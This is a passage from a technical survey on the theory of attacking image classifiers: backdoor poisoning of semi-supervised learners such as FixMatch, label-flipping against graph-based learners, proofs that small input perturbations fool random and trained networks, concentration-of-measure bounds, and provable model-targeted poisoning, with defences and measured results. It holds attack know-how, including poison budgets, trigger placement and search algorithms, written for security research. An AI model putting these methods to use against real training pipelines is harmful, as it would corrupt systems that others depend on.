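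Shejwalkar and colleagues tested 18 combinations of dataset and learning method, poisoning 0.2 per cent of the data in nearly all of them. In 14 combinations, the network gave the attacker's label to more than 80 per cent of triggered images. In the other four, the rate was between 49.8 and 57.1 per cent. These figures are medians of three or five runs, except on CIFAR-100, where each method was run once. A median of 88 per cent over five runs means that at least three runs reached 88 per cent or more, but the other two could have failed.

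The attack was most effective when between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of the data was poisoned. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that with more poison, some of the poisoned pictures got other pseudo-labels, so the network no longer linked the grid to a single class.

Connor and Emanuele found a similar limit on how much an attacker should alter each poisoned image. They put a trigger in the four corners of 500 CIFAR-10 images from the target class, or 1 per cent of the data, and used PGD to make the images harder to classify. With pixel changes of at most 8 on the usual scale, the backdoor worked on an average of 93.6 per cent of triggered images under FixMatch, compared with 82.6 per cent when the same network was trained on labelled data. With no changes beyond the trigger, the figures were 73.7 and 32.9 per cent. Larger changes further strengthened the attack on labelled data but made it fail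 completely against FixMatch.

The difference comes from the pseudo-labels. In labelled data, a heavily altered picture keeps the label "horse" however little it resembles one, so the network has to rely on the trigger. FixMatch gives such pictures many different labels, so the trigger no longer predicts the label. In the most effective poison, therefore, most pictures got the target label and a few were confusing enough that the network needed the trigger. In one test, a few strongly altered pictures improved the attack, but it failed when they made up a quarter of the 500.

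During training, the attack success rate stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. At that point the network gave nearly all the poisoned images the target label, including some it had previously assigned to another class with high confidence.

A theorem about these backdoors would need both a lower and an upper limit on the amount of poison, and some control over which pseudo-labels the poisoned images receive.

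### Defences and hidden damage

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence designed around the weaknesses of these triggers. It blurs images to weaken fine repetitive patterns like the grid. Early in training, it teaches the network which classes an unlabelled image does *not* belong to, because a trigger is less useful for ruling out every other class than for predicting one. Later, it mixes unlabelled images with labelled ones so the trigger appears alongside many labels.

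The defence reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7 to 1.8 per cent. Its effect on clean accuracy was mixed, although the abstract reports no loss. For FixMatch under the grid attack, clean accuracy fell from 71.1 to 65.4 per cent on CIFAR-100 and rose slightly on STL-10. All five attacks tested were older than the defence, so none was adapted to it. An adaptive attack might use a smoother trigger.

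Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem, but it is about ordinary accuracy. It bounds the trained classifier's excess error by terms that shrink as the data grows, plus a term proportional to the average error in the pseudo-labels. The bound does not cover images with a trigger, so the evidence that the defence stops backdoors is entirely experimental.

Clean accuracy is also a poor indicator of problems in the unlabelled data. *C-Score* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied accidental contamination rather than deliberate poisoning, by adding irrelevant images to the unlabelled pool for CIFAR-10. When images of house numbers made up half of the pool, FixMatch's accuracy fell only from 71.3 to 70.5 per cent, well within the variation between seeds, but a measure of how far the network's predictions were concentrated in a few classes almost quadrupled.

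Researchers have also extended backdoor attacks to models that learn without labels. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) targets networks that sort images into groups. According to the paper, earlier studies mostly poisoned general-purpose image models and measured the effect on tasks the models were later trained for, such as classification.

### Learners with an exact formula

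Graph-based learners are far easier to analyse. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, study *label propagation*, which starts by computing a similarity between every two examples:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²).

The similarity is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. The learner then keeps the known labels fixed and picks values for the unlabelled examples that minimise

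Σ Sᵢⱼ(ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)²,

which penalises similar examples for having different values. The solution is

ŷ_u = K·y_l, with K = (D_uu − S_uu)⁻¹ S_ul.

Here y_l lists the known labels and ŷ_u lists the predictions. S_uu holds the similarities between unlabelled examples, S_ul holds their similarities to the labelled ones, and the diagonal matrix D_uu holds each unlabelled example's total similarity to all examples on its diagonal. Each prediction is a weighted average of the known labels, and K contains the weights.

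Suppose an unlabelled example has similarity 3/4 to an example labelled +1 and 1/4 to one labelled −1, and there are no other examples. Its prediction is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5, so the learner labels it +1. If the attacker changes the first label to −1, the prediction becomes −1. The learner uses no random seed or training run, so anyone who has the data and γ can calculate the attack's exact effect in advance.

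Liu and colleagues consider attackers who change the known labels. If the labels are numbers, such as house prices, the attacker adds to them a vector δ of limited length, and the predictions change by exactly Kδ. The predictions change most when δ points in the direction that K stretches most, which can be computed with standard linear algebra. An attacker who also knows the true values of the unlabelled examples can maximise the actual error instead. This problem is not convex, but Liu and colleagues prove that their gradient method still finds the best possible δ, except in a special case that almost never arises in practice. No attack on a deep network described so far has been proved optimal.

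When labels are +1 or −1, the attacker can flip a limited number of them. The formula still gives the exact effect of any chosen set of flips, but finding the best set is NP-hard. With 1,000 labelled examples and 30 flips, there are more than 10⁵⁷ possible sets. Liu and colleagues use approximate searches that are not guaranteed to find the best one. Proving that no other set is more harmful requires a certificate, which researchers have computed for label poisoning of some graph networks.

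Even approximate searches found highly damaging attacks. On a task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, with 50 labelled examples, flipping three labels reduced accuracy from 98.46 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. (The abstract says two flips were enough.) A text-classification task with 1,000 labels took about 30 flips. In the classification tasks, an attacker who used the learner's own predictions in place of the true labels of the unlabelled examples chose almost exactly the same flips.

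*Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (Franci, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) simplifies the search for labels to flip. The attack estimates each labelled example's influence from its direct similarity to the unlabelled ones, ignoring influence that passes through other examples, and flips the most influential labels. The attacker has to know the data, but not the true labels of the unlabelled examples or which graph-based algorithm the victim uses. On average, the attack raised the error rate by 50 per cent more than Liu and colleagues' method did.

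The correlation between Franci and colleagues' influence score and the actual error after poisoning ranged from 0.31 to 0.99, so the score was a poor guide in some settings. The exact weights in K give a guarantee rather than an estimate. If one labelled example has more than half of the weight in a prediction, flipping its label will always flip the prediction, because the other labels together cannot outweigh it.

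### A path attack with a proof

A path of unlabelled poison also has a provable effect if the learner is simple enough. In this invented example, the learner repeatedly finds the unlabelled point closest to any labelled point, gives it the labelled point's label, and never changes the new label.

All the points lie on a line. A labelled point of class A is at 0, a labelled point of class B is at 10, and an unlabelled target is at 8. Without poison, the target gets label B, because it is 2 away from the B point and 8 from the A point. The attacker wants the target to get label A.

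Suppose the attacker adds four unlabelled points, at 1.6, 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4. Every gap from 0 to 8 is then 1.6, which is less than the gap of 2 between the target and the B point. The learner therefore labels each poison point A in turn, and then the target. A single poison point at 4 fails because it leaves gaps of 4, so the learner crosses the gap of 2 first and labels the target B.

In general, a point gets its label along the path whose largest gap is smallest. Let r be the smallest number such that some path leads from a point labelled A to the target x in steps no longer than r, and let s be the same number for paths from points labelled B. If r < s, the learner labels x as A.

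To prove this, suppose that x gets label B instead. The label then reached x by passing from point to point, starting at a labelled B point. This is a path from B to x, so at least one of its steps has length s or more. Just before the learner took that step, x had no label.

Now consider the path from A to x whose steps are all r or shorter. At that same moment, its first point had a label and its last point, x, did not, so somewhere along the path a labelled point was next to an unlabelled one at a distance of at most r. The learner always takes the shortest available step, and r is less than s, so it could not have taken the longer step. This contradiction proves the rule. The argument works in any number of dimensions and with any measure of distance.

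The rule also determines how many poison points the attack needs. With n poison points, the distance of 8 is divided into n + 1 steps, at least one of which is 8/(n + 1) or longer. With three points, the largest gap is at least 2, which only ties with B, so the attacker needs at least four. If clean B points fill the space from 8 to 10 at gaps of 0.5, the attacker needs 8/(n + 1) < 0.5, which takes at least sixteen points.

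The attacker does not have to know exactly where the clean points are. Suppose the attacker knows only that, with probability 95 per cent, the clean points leave a gap of at least 0.3 between 8 and 10. Twenty-six evenly spaced poison points have gaps of about 0.296, so the attack is formally guaranteed to succeed with probability at least 95 per cent.

### Where the proof fails for a deep network

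The first obstacle is that a network has no fixed distance between images. Two blends are "close" if training on one changes the network's prediction on the other, and whether it does depends on the current weights. In the example, the attacker can work out in advance that even spacing is best. For a network, the best spacing may change during training, and Carlini's attempts to calculate it failed.

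The proof also relies on labels being permanent, so that once the learner has labelled a poison point A, the next step can build on it. FixMatch can revise any pseudo-label, and the abrupt changes that Connor and Emanuele recorded show that it sometimes revises many at once. In the example, labels can also spread only from labelled points, but Carlini's attacks without a labelled source showed that labels can start in the middle of a path.

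Augmentation turns each image into a random collection of altered copies, so chance partly determines whether the label passes from one blend to the next. If a path has 50 steps and a proof bounds the chance of failure at each one separately, adding up those bounds guarantees 95 per cent success only if they average 0.1 per cent or less. Random training also makes it useful to repeat a poison point, which would change nothing in the example. Carlini found that inserting the same blend twice worked better than inserting it once, because the network trains on it twice as often.

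Carlini found that one dense path worked better than several sparse ones with the same total number of blends, as the largest-gap rule would predict. This result supports some of the intuition, but it does not prove that the label reaches the target.

### What theories of self-training could add

A proof might avoid following the label step by step if it could describe the network that training ends with. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) do this for clean data in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. Their main assumption is called *expansion*. Let V be any small set of images from one class, and let N(V) be all the images that are near V or that slight changes such as augmentation can connect to it. Expansion requires

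P(N(V)) ≥ min( c·P(V), 1 ),

where P is the probability of drawing an image in the set and c is a constant greater than 1. If c is 4, for example, any set containing 1 per cent of bird pictures has neighbours that make up at least 4 per cent of them. The theory also assumes that images from different classes are rarely neighbours.

Under these assumptions, a network can correct its own mistakes. A small set of wrongly labelled birds has many correctly labelled neighbours, so a network that has to treat neighbours alike fits more of the labels if it corrects the wrong ones than if it changes their neighbours' labels to match. Wei and colleagues prove that if the initial pseudo-labels are accurate enough, the network that best fits them while treating neighbours alike makes fewer errors than the pseudo-labels contain.

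An attacker could try to reverse this argument. If the target has more poisoned neighbours than clean ones, treating neighbours alike might favour the wrong label. The proof would have to show that every network with a low enough loss on the poisoned data mislabels the target. It would not have to track each pseudo-label, but it would still have to show that SGD reaches a loss that low.

The existing theorem does not directly apply to poisoned data, because the attacker deliberately breaks its assumptions. A path of blended images links two classes that should be far apart, and a blend halfway between a bird and a plane has no correct label. The blends also have few neighbours other than one another, so a wrongly labelled blend lacks the many correctly labelled neighbours that the expansion assumption requires. Carlini's detection method relies on much the same isolation.

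Weakening the theorem's assumptions to allow a little poison would not let it rule out these attacks, because it only bounds average error. A version that tolerated fifty blends, or 0.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pool, could still guarantee high overall accuracy. But the attacker needs only one mistake, which changes accuracy on 10,000 test images by just 0.01 percentage points. A backdoor is even harder to rule out, because images with the trigger are so rare in clean data that a network could mislabel all of them with almost no effect on its average error.

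## Theorems about altered inputs

One can prove that an evasion attack works by treating the trained network as a fixed function, regardless of how SGD produced it. The theorems cover whole classes of models, and most extend a one-line fact about linear classifiers.

### The distance to a linear boundary

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results, f(x) = w·x. It gives one label if the sum is positive and another if it is negative. Adding a change v to the input changes the output by w·v, which is at most ‖w‖·‖v‖ and reaches that value when v points along w. The nearest point on the boundary is therefore at a distance of

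|w·x| / ‖w‖.

Suppose the input x has d values and the weights w are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The positive and negative terms in w·x largely cancel, so its size is typically only about σ‖x‖. The length of w is close to σ√d, because it is computed from squares, which cannot cancel. Dividing the first by the second gives a distance to the boundary of about ‖x‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, this is about 1.8 per cent of the input's length. The distance is below 3.6 per cent for 95 per cent of random linear classifiers.

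If the limit applies to each pixel value separately, the best attack changes every value by the full amount in whichever direction moves the output toward the boundary. For an image with typical values of 128 on the scale from 0 to 255, a change of about 3 per value usually reaches the boundary, because all 3,072 changes push the output the same way. The customary limit of 8 is enough for more than 99 per cent of random linear classifiers, provided no value runs into 0 or 255.

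### The argument for random networks

A deep network is not linear, but the same reasoning works if it is nearly linear around the input. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give a simple version of the argument. Take a network f with a single output whose sign decides the label, and an input x with a positive output. Suppose that for some numbers a and C:

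1. The output f(x) is at most a.
2. The gradient of f at x, taken with respect to the input, has length at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most C/3.

Conditions 2 and 3 imply that the gradient has length at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 everywhere within that distance. An attacker who follows it downhill for a distance of 2a/C therefore lowers the output by at least

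(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3.

The output was initially at most a, so it is now negative and the label has flipped. A single straight step of the same length also flips the label, because the slope in the direction of the original gradient stays at or above 2C/3 throughout the step.

For example, if a = 2 and C = 1, a step of length 4 lowers the output by at least 2.67. These values are plausible for a random network when the input has length √d. For d = 3,072, that length is 55.4, so the step is about 7 per cent as long as the input.

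For random weights, conditions 1 and 2 follow from much the same cancellation as in the linear case. Condition 3 is harder to prove, particularly for ReLU units, whose contribution to the gradient changes abruptly when they switch on or off. A step of length 4 in a direction chosen without seeing the weights switches only about 2.3 per cent of the units in a random first layer of this size. But an attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights, so the proof has to cover every direction at once. Several proofs do this by laying a fine grid over the neighbourhood of x and adding up the chances of failure at the grid points, which is why they need limits on the network's width.

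### Successive extensions

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, flips the output of most random ReLU networks within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof assumes that the networks narrow sharply from layer to layer. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed this assumption for networks with one hidden layer and showed that one step is enough. They note that for ReLU networks, a single direction computed from the weights alone would work for different inputs.

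In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to several layers. They also found that it fails if the depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, because a random ReLU network then computes almost the same output for every input, so altering an input does not flip its label.

The width limits left open the possibility that extremely wide networks were safer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, ruled this out by proving near-linearity only along the gradient, the one direction the attack uses. The gradient depends on the random weights, which makes the proof harder. But in a two-layer network, it depends on them mostly through the first layer's response to x, and the part of the weights that does not affect this response remains as random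 as before.

All of these results are for fully connected networks, but image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers convolutional networks with a different argument. If the first layer's weights are equally likely to point in any direction, then feeding a fixed input to a random network is equivalent to feeding a randomly rotated input to a fixed network. If the activation is also odd, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z), the output is positive for half of the rotations and negative for the other half. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign, so a small change to the input can usually flip the sign of the output. This proves that an adversarial example exists but gives no method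 for finding it. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel showed that a single gradient step finds one, and at a smaller distance from the input.

The table lists the assumptions, with d for the number of values in the input.

| Proof | Network and depth | Width | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, fixed depth | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | ReLU | Gradient flow or many small steps |
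| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, two layers | Smooth: less than exponential in d. ReLU: from about d·log²d up to exp(d^0.24) | Smooth or ReLU | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, fixed depth | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | One step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, two or more layers | Must grow, but at any rate | Nearly any continuous function | One step |
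| Daniely | Convolutional, any depth (ReLU: fixed) | Any (ReLU: channels must outgrow a logarithm of the input size) | Odd or ReLU | None given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth | Channels may not grow much between layers | Smooth, which excludes ReLU | One step |

### Do the conditions fit real sizes?

Most of these theorems hold for "large enough" networks, which can mean impossibly large ones. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that every layer, including the input, has at least (Cℓ·log D)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the width of the widest layer and C is an unspecified constant. Even with C = 1 and one hidden layer, the input would need more than 10⁷⁸⁰ values, so the theorem as proved covers no network that anybody could build. The large exponent probably comes from the method of proof, since Bubeck and colleagues saw the effect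 in experiments on ordinary multi-layer networks.

The convolutional theorems work poorly for photographs. In Daniely's result for odd activations, the guaranteed distance shrinks as the number of channels at each position grows, and a colour photograph has only three. With four channels (the theorem needs an even number) and 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed distance is at least 3.8 times the length of the input, which is too large to be useful. For a fully connected first layer with 3,072 inputs, it is about 20 per cent of the input's length. Daniely and Mehalel obtain a distance that shrinks as the total number of values in the input grows, but they require the number of channels in every layer, including the input, to exceed a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. This requirement rises with the number of pixels, while a photograph still has three channels.

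A random network has also learned nothing, so on a two-class problem it gives the right label about half the time, and flipping its output corrects an error about as often as it causes one. These theorems prove that networks are sensitive before training, but they don't establish whether training removes that sensitivity.

### Two-layer networks after training

Training makes the weights depend on the data, so the terms of w·x no longer have to cancel. If a linear classifier's weights equal the input x, the distance from x to the boundary is ‖x‖, the input's full length. So training could in principle make a network far more robust than a random one.

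Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that for one kind of network and data it does not. They consider two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained by gradient flow with a logistic or exponential loss to separate two classes. They build on an earlier theorem about how such training ends. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss goes to zero and the weights keep growing, while their direction settles at a stationary point of the problem

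minimise ‖θ‖² so that yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ is the list of all weights and yᵢ is +1 or −1. Vardi and colleagues can therefore skip the course of training and study these stationary points, which is how they avoid the main difficulty of proofs about SGD.

The training inputs must have length √d and be nearly at right angles to one another. If q is the largest |xᵢ·xⱼ| between two different examples, the number of examples m can be at most

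(d + 1) / (3(q + 1)).

Under this condition, every stationary point is vulnerable to a perturbation that is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ. Subtracting this same vector from any training example of class +1, or adding it to any of class −1, flips the network's output. If neither class is rare, the vector's length is at most a constant times √(d/m).

A linear classifier shows why the weights end up fragile. Suppose there are m = 1,024 examples at right angles to each other, each of length √d, with d = 3,072. The smallest weights that give every example an output of +1 or −1 are w = (1/d)·Σ yᵢxᵢ, which have length √(m/d). The boundary is then √(d/m) = 1.7 from each example, or 3 per cent of the example's length. Because w is a sum over all the examples, a small move along it changes an input's similarity to every one of them at once.

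A ReLU network can be much more robust on the same data if it has one hidden unit for each example, with weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1, so that each unit outputs 1 for its own example and 0 for the rest. Vardi and colleagues prove that flipping any label in such a network requires changing the input by more than √d/4, about 13.9 here, which is eight times the distance for the linear classifier. But gradient flow ends at networks whose labels can be flipped by changes of the same order as those that flip the linear classifier's.

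The change depends only on the training data, so an attacker who has that data can compute it in advance without seeing the network. The theorem guarantees that the change works on every such network that reaches zero loss, whatever its width or starting weights, whereas the experiments on transferred attacks gave only averages over particular pairs of networks.

The class is restrictive, however. Random inputs of CIFAR-10's dimension are nearly at right angles to one another, but the bound on m still typically allows only about eight of them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, many of which resemble one another. Vardi and colleagues relax the condition by counting only the examples exactly at the margin, which are those with the smallest value of yᵢ·f(xᵢ). In their experiments, the shared change also flipped almost every label when there were far more examples than dimensions. The theorem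 covers the training examples but does not guarantee success on new inputs.

Later work uses clustered data. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes an earlier proof that gradient descent can produce a network with perfect accuracy on clean inputs of this type that is still vulnerable to small changes, although fully robust networks exist. It then analyses the course of training and attributes the weakness to hidden units that learn an average of the cluster centres instead of individual centres. The outcome depends on the setting, however, as *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that gradient flow learns robust classifiers for certain mixtures of Gaussian clusters.

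### Attacks on any classifier at all

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a theorem that applies to any classifier that makes some mistakes. Its other conditions are all on the data.

Suppose a classifier errs on a region E of the input space, and a random input falls in E with probability α. An attacker who can move an input by up to ε succeeds on every input within ε of E. The attacker's success rate is therefore the probability of this expanded region, and a proof that the attack works only has to show that this probability grows quickly with ε. A distribution is *concentrated* if expanding any region of non-negligible probability by a small distance gives a region with probability close to 1.

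The standard Gaussian distribution in many dimensions is an example. Of all regions with probability α, the one that expands most slowly is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The attacker's success rate is therefore at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) + ε ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t. For a classifier with 1 per cent error, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so ε = 4.65 guarantees success on 99 per cent of inputs. In 3,072 dimensions that is about 8 per cent of an input's typical length. Similar results hold for points on a sphere, and for inputs made of n independent parts, where changing a number of parts proportional to √n is enough.

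An attack succeeds here if the classifier's prediction for the altered input differs from that input's own true label. This agrees with the usual definition as long as small changes do not alter the true label.

Daniely and Schacham object that this kind of result does not address what is puzzling about adversarial examples. If the data alone makes every classifier vulnerable, people should be vulnerable too, yet people classify the altered photographs correctly. They think the interesting cases are those where a robust classifier exists, and their own theorem allows for such cases because it attributes the vulnerability to the network.

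### Poisoning with genuine examples

The same theorem gives a poisoning attack if we treat the whole training set, rather than a single input, as the point the attacker moves. The training set has m independent examples, and the distance between two training sets is the number of examples in which they differ. Let S be the collection of all training sets from which a given learner produces a bad outcome, such as labelling a chosen plane "bird". If a random clean training set falls in S with probability p, then nearly every training set is close to one in S.

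A standard result called McDiarmid's inequality shows how close. Changing one example changes the distance to S by at most 1, and for such a quantity the inequality bounds the chance of straying far from the average in either direction. The chance of a distance of zero is p, which limits the average to √(m·ln(1/p)/2). A second application shows that, with probability 1 − δ, the number of examples to replace is at most

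√(m/2) · ( √ln(1/p) + √ln(1/δ) ).

With 50,000 examples and p = δ = 1 per cent, this is 679 examples, or 1.4 per cent of the data. If the bad outcome happens in only one in a million clean training sets, the number rises to 927.

The guarantee holds for any learner, including a deep network trained by SGD with a fixed seed. Few guarantees in the field are this general. The replacements are genuine, correctly labelled examples, so someone who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong. Experiments on clean-label poisoning of deep networks used budgets of a similar size.

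The conditions favour the attacker in other ways, however. The attacker sees the entire training set and then replaces chosen examples, whereas most experimental attacks only add examples or slightly alter some. If the seed is unknown, the bad outcome has to be redefined, for instance as "more than 90 per cent of seeds mislabel the plane", and this outcome must already have some probability p of happening with clean data. If no clean training set would lead the network to mislabel a picture, p is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

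Finding the replacements is a separate problem, and trying random nearby training sets is impractical. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives an algorithm that needs only a supply of fresh examples and a way to test whether a training set is in S. It goes through the training examples in order and decides which to replace based on how strongly each one affects the probability of the bad outcome. The number of replacements matches the existence theorem up to a constant factor, and the running time is polynomial in m/(pδ). An earlier algorithm worked only when p was fairly large.

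A polynomial-time attack is still far from practical here, because each test requires training a network. With the numbers above, m/(pδ) is 500 million. Even if the algorithm needed only that many training runs, at one minute each, they would take about 950 years on one processor. Etesami and colleagues also prove that some simpler methods, including any that fix all their tests in advance, need exponentially many tests. Attacks such as gradient matching run in hours because they use the network's gradients, but they have no comparable guarantee.

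The algorithm also works for evasion when the parts of the input are independent of one another. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

### Are photographs concentrated?

If real images were concentrated, the 2018 theorem would explain why nobody has trained a fully robust image classifier. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether they are by searching for a counterexample, a region that contains a given share of the images but grows as little as possible when expanded. Such a region could be the set of errors of a fairly robust classifier. For CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of at most 8, they found one that grew from 5.94 to 18.13 per cent of test images.

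Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found regions that grew much less. They searched only half-spaces, whose expansion has an exact formula. On artificial Gaussian data, their method gave 84.18 per cent, where the true answer was 84.13 per cent. For both searches, the table shows the share of held-out images in the region before and after expansion.

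| Dataset | Largest pixel change (0–255 scale) | 2019 search (%) | 2021 search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5 | 1.15 → 7.24 | 1.25 → 1.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 5.94 → 18.13 | 5.22 → 6.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 5.28 → 28.83 | 5.19 → 7.34 |
| SVHN | 2.55 | 8.83 → 10.17 | 5.23 → 5.56 |

On CIFAR-10, concentration therefore forces at most about one extra percentage point of error under attack on a classifier with 5 per cent error. Attacks on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues raised its error from about 13 per cent to more than 50 per cent. The 2019 search had suggested that their MNIST network was close to the best possible, because its error under attack was 10.70 per cent and the estimated lower limit was 8.28 per cent. The regions found in 2021 undermine that conclusion too.

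These measurements are good evidence against concentration as the main cause of adversarial examples in these datasets. They do not show that robust classifiers are achievable, because a classifier whose error region is exactly one half-space may be impossible to learn.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that the search allows unrealistic errors. For two Gaussian clusters with different labels, the region that expands most slowly is on the far side of one cluster, where any sensible classifier would be right. Real classifiers tend to err on ambiguous images. They measured ambiguity from the answers of several human annotators, adding the share who did not choose the assigned label to the share who chose the most popular alternative. An image that 70 per cent called a cat and 30 per cent a dog scores 0.6 if its label is "cat".

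They then searched only among regions about as ambiguous as the errors of the best current models. The resulting limits on robustness were much lower than the earlier ones, which suggests that ambiguous images explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does. But the limits apply only to classifiers whose errors are that ambiguous, and a new training method could produce errors of another kind.

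### Trained deep networks

None of these theorems shows that ordinary training on a realistic dataset leaves a deep network vulnerable to small changes in its inputs. The random-network theorems do not apply to trained networks, the theorem by Vardi and colleagues does not apply to deep networks or most datasets, and the concentration theorems apply only to data unlike photographs.

Daniely and Schacham come closest to a theorem that can be applied to trained networks. Their proof works for any ReLU network whose weight matrices have a certain property, whether or not the weights are random. Roughly, each layer must be able to move its outputs in every direction even when a large share of its inputs are switched off. A trained network might have this property, but the definition involves every large subset of a layer's inputs, and there are far too many to check. They also trained networks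 of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, and attacked 1,000 images scaled to a length of 28. For most images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. This matches the theory's prediction but does not show that the networks had the property.

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear around their inputs. Adversarially trained networks apparently do not stay nearly linear. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 20 steps of projected gradient descent lowered accuracy about ten percentage points more than one step did. If the gradient hardly changed within the permitted distance, the extra steps would have made little difference. Bubeck and colleagues describe this difference between one-step and multi-step attacks as a challenge for theory.

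The three conditions are sufficient for an attack but not necessary, so a network that violates them can still be easy to fool. For example, many of the broken defences that masked their gradients violated the second condition.

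## Theorems about poisoned training data

The concentration theorems guarantee that poisoning works against any learner if clean data already leads to the bad outcome with some probability. Other theorems drop this condition but assume more about the learner. The weakest of these show only that each training step moves in the attacker's favour. The most precise give a backdoor's exact success rate, but only for a model with a single nonlinear unit.

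### Progress at each step

Geiping and colleagues proved a result of the weakest kind for gradient matching. Let A(θ) be the network's loss on the target picture when its label is the attacker's, so the attacker wants A to be small. Let g be the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned data. A training step of size α changes the weights from θ to θ − αg. If the gradient of A changes by at most M per unit of distance, then

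A(θ − αg) ≤ A(θ) − α·(∇A·g) + (M/2)·α²·‖g‖².

The middle term lowers A when g points in roughly the same direction as ∇A. The last term limits the error from treating A as a straight slope. A step therefore always lowers A if

α < 2·‖∇A‖·cos(angle between ∇A and g) / (M·‖g‖).

The attacker cannot check this condition in advance, and even if it holds at every step, the label may never change. Suppose A starts at 3, the first step lowers it by 0.5, and each later step lowers it by half as much as the one before. A then keeps falling but never reaches 2, and even at 2 the network would give the attacker's label a probability of only about 14 per cent.

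Lu and colleagues make the related objection that gradient matching aligns only the directions of two gradients, so it does not guarantee that retraining will reach any particular weights.

### Steering a convex learner to a chosen model

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) proves that an attacker can bring some learners as close as desired to a chosen model. The learner must have a convex loss and a suitable penalty on large weights, so that training has one solution regardless of the random seed. The attacker knows the clean data and the training procedure, and can add examples with any features and labels.

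The attacker first picks a target model, such as one that labels everybody in a particular group as a high earner, and then repeats three steps:

1. Train a model on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Find the example on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. Add that example to the poison.

The proof comes from the theory of online learning, which studies learners that receive examples one at a time. A learner that always switches to the model with the lowest total loss so far cannot do much worse overall than any fixed model. Its total excess loss, called *regret*, grows only like log T over T examples. The attacker picks each example to make the excess over the target model as large as possible. Since T of these largest possible gaps add up to a limited total, the smallest of them must be small:

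gap ≤ ( regret(T) + L(target) − L(clean) ) / (γT).

Here L(target) and L(clean) are the losses of the target model and the unpoisoned model on the clean data, and γ is a constant that depends on the target and the task. The gap shrinks roughly like (log T)/T. A target model that fits the clean data fairly well is easier to reach.

Suya and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs to produce the target model. Suppose another model's total loss on the clean data is 500 lower than the target's. Training won't produce the target unless the poisoned examples make up that difference. If each one can add at most 2 more to the other model's loss than to the target's, the attacker needs at least 250. The full formula also accounts for the penalty on large weights. Any comparison model gives a valid lower bound, so the attacker can try many and keep the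 largest bound.

The table compares this minimum with the number of examples the attack used against support vector machines, a type of linear classifier.

| Task and number of clean examples | Aim | Poison used | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 15,682 | Mislabel group 1 | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| Income, 15,682 | Mislabel group 2 | 2,097 | 1,831 |
| Income, 15,682 | Mislabel group 3 | 2,163 | 1,863 |
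| Digits 1 and 7, 13,007 | 5% error | 1,737 | 874 |
| Digits 1 and 7, 13,007 | 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Dogs and fish, 1,800 | 10% error | 32 | 15 |
| Dogs and fish, 1,800 | 30% error | 169 | 83 |

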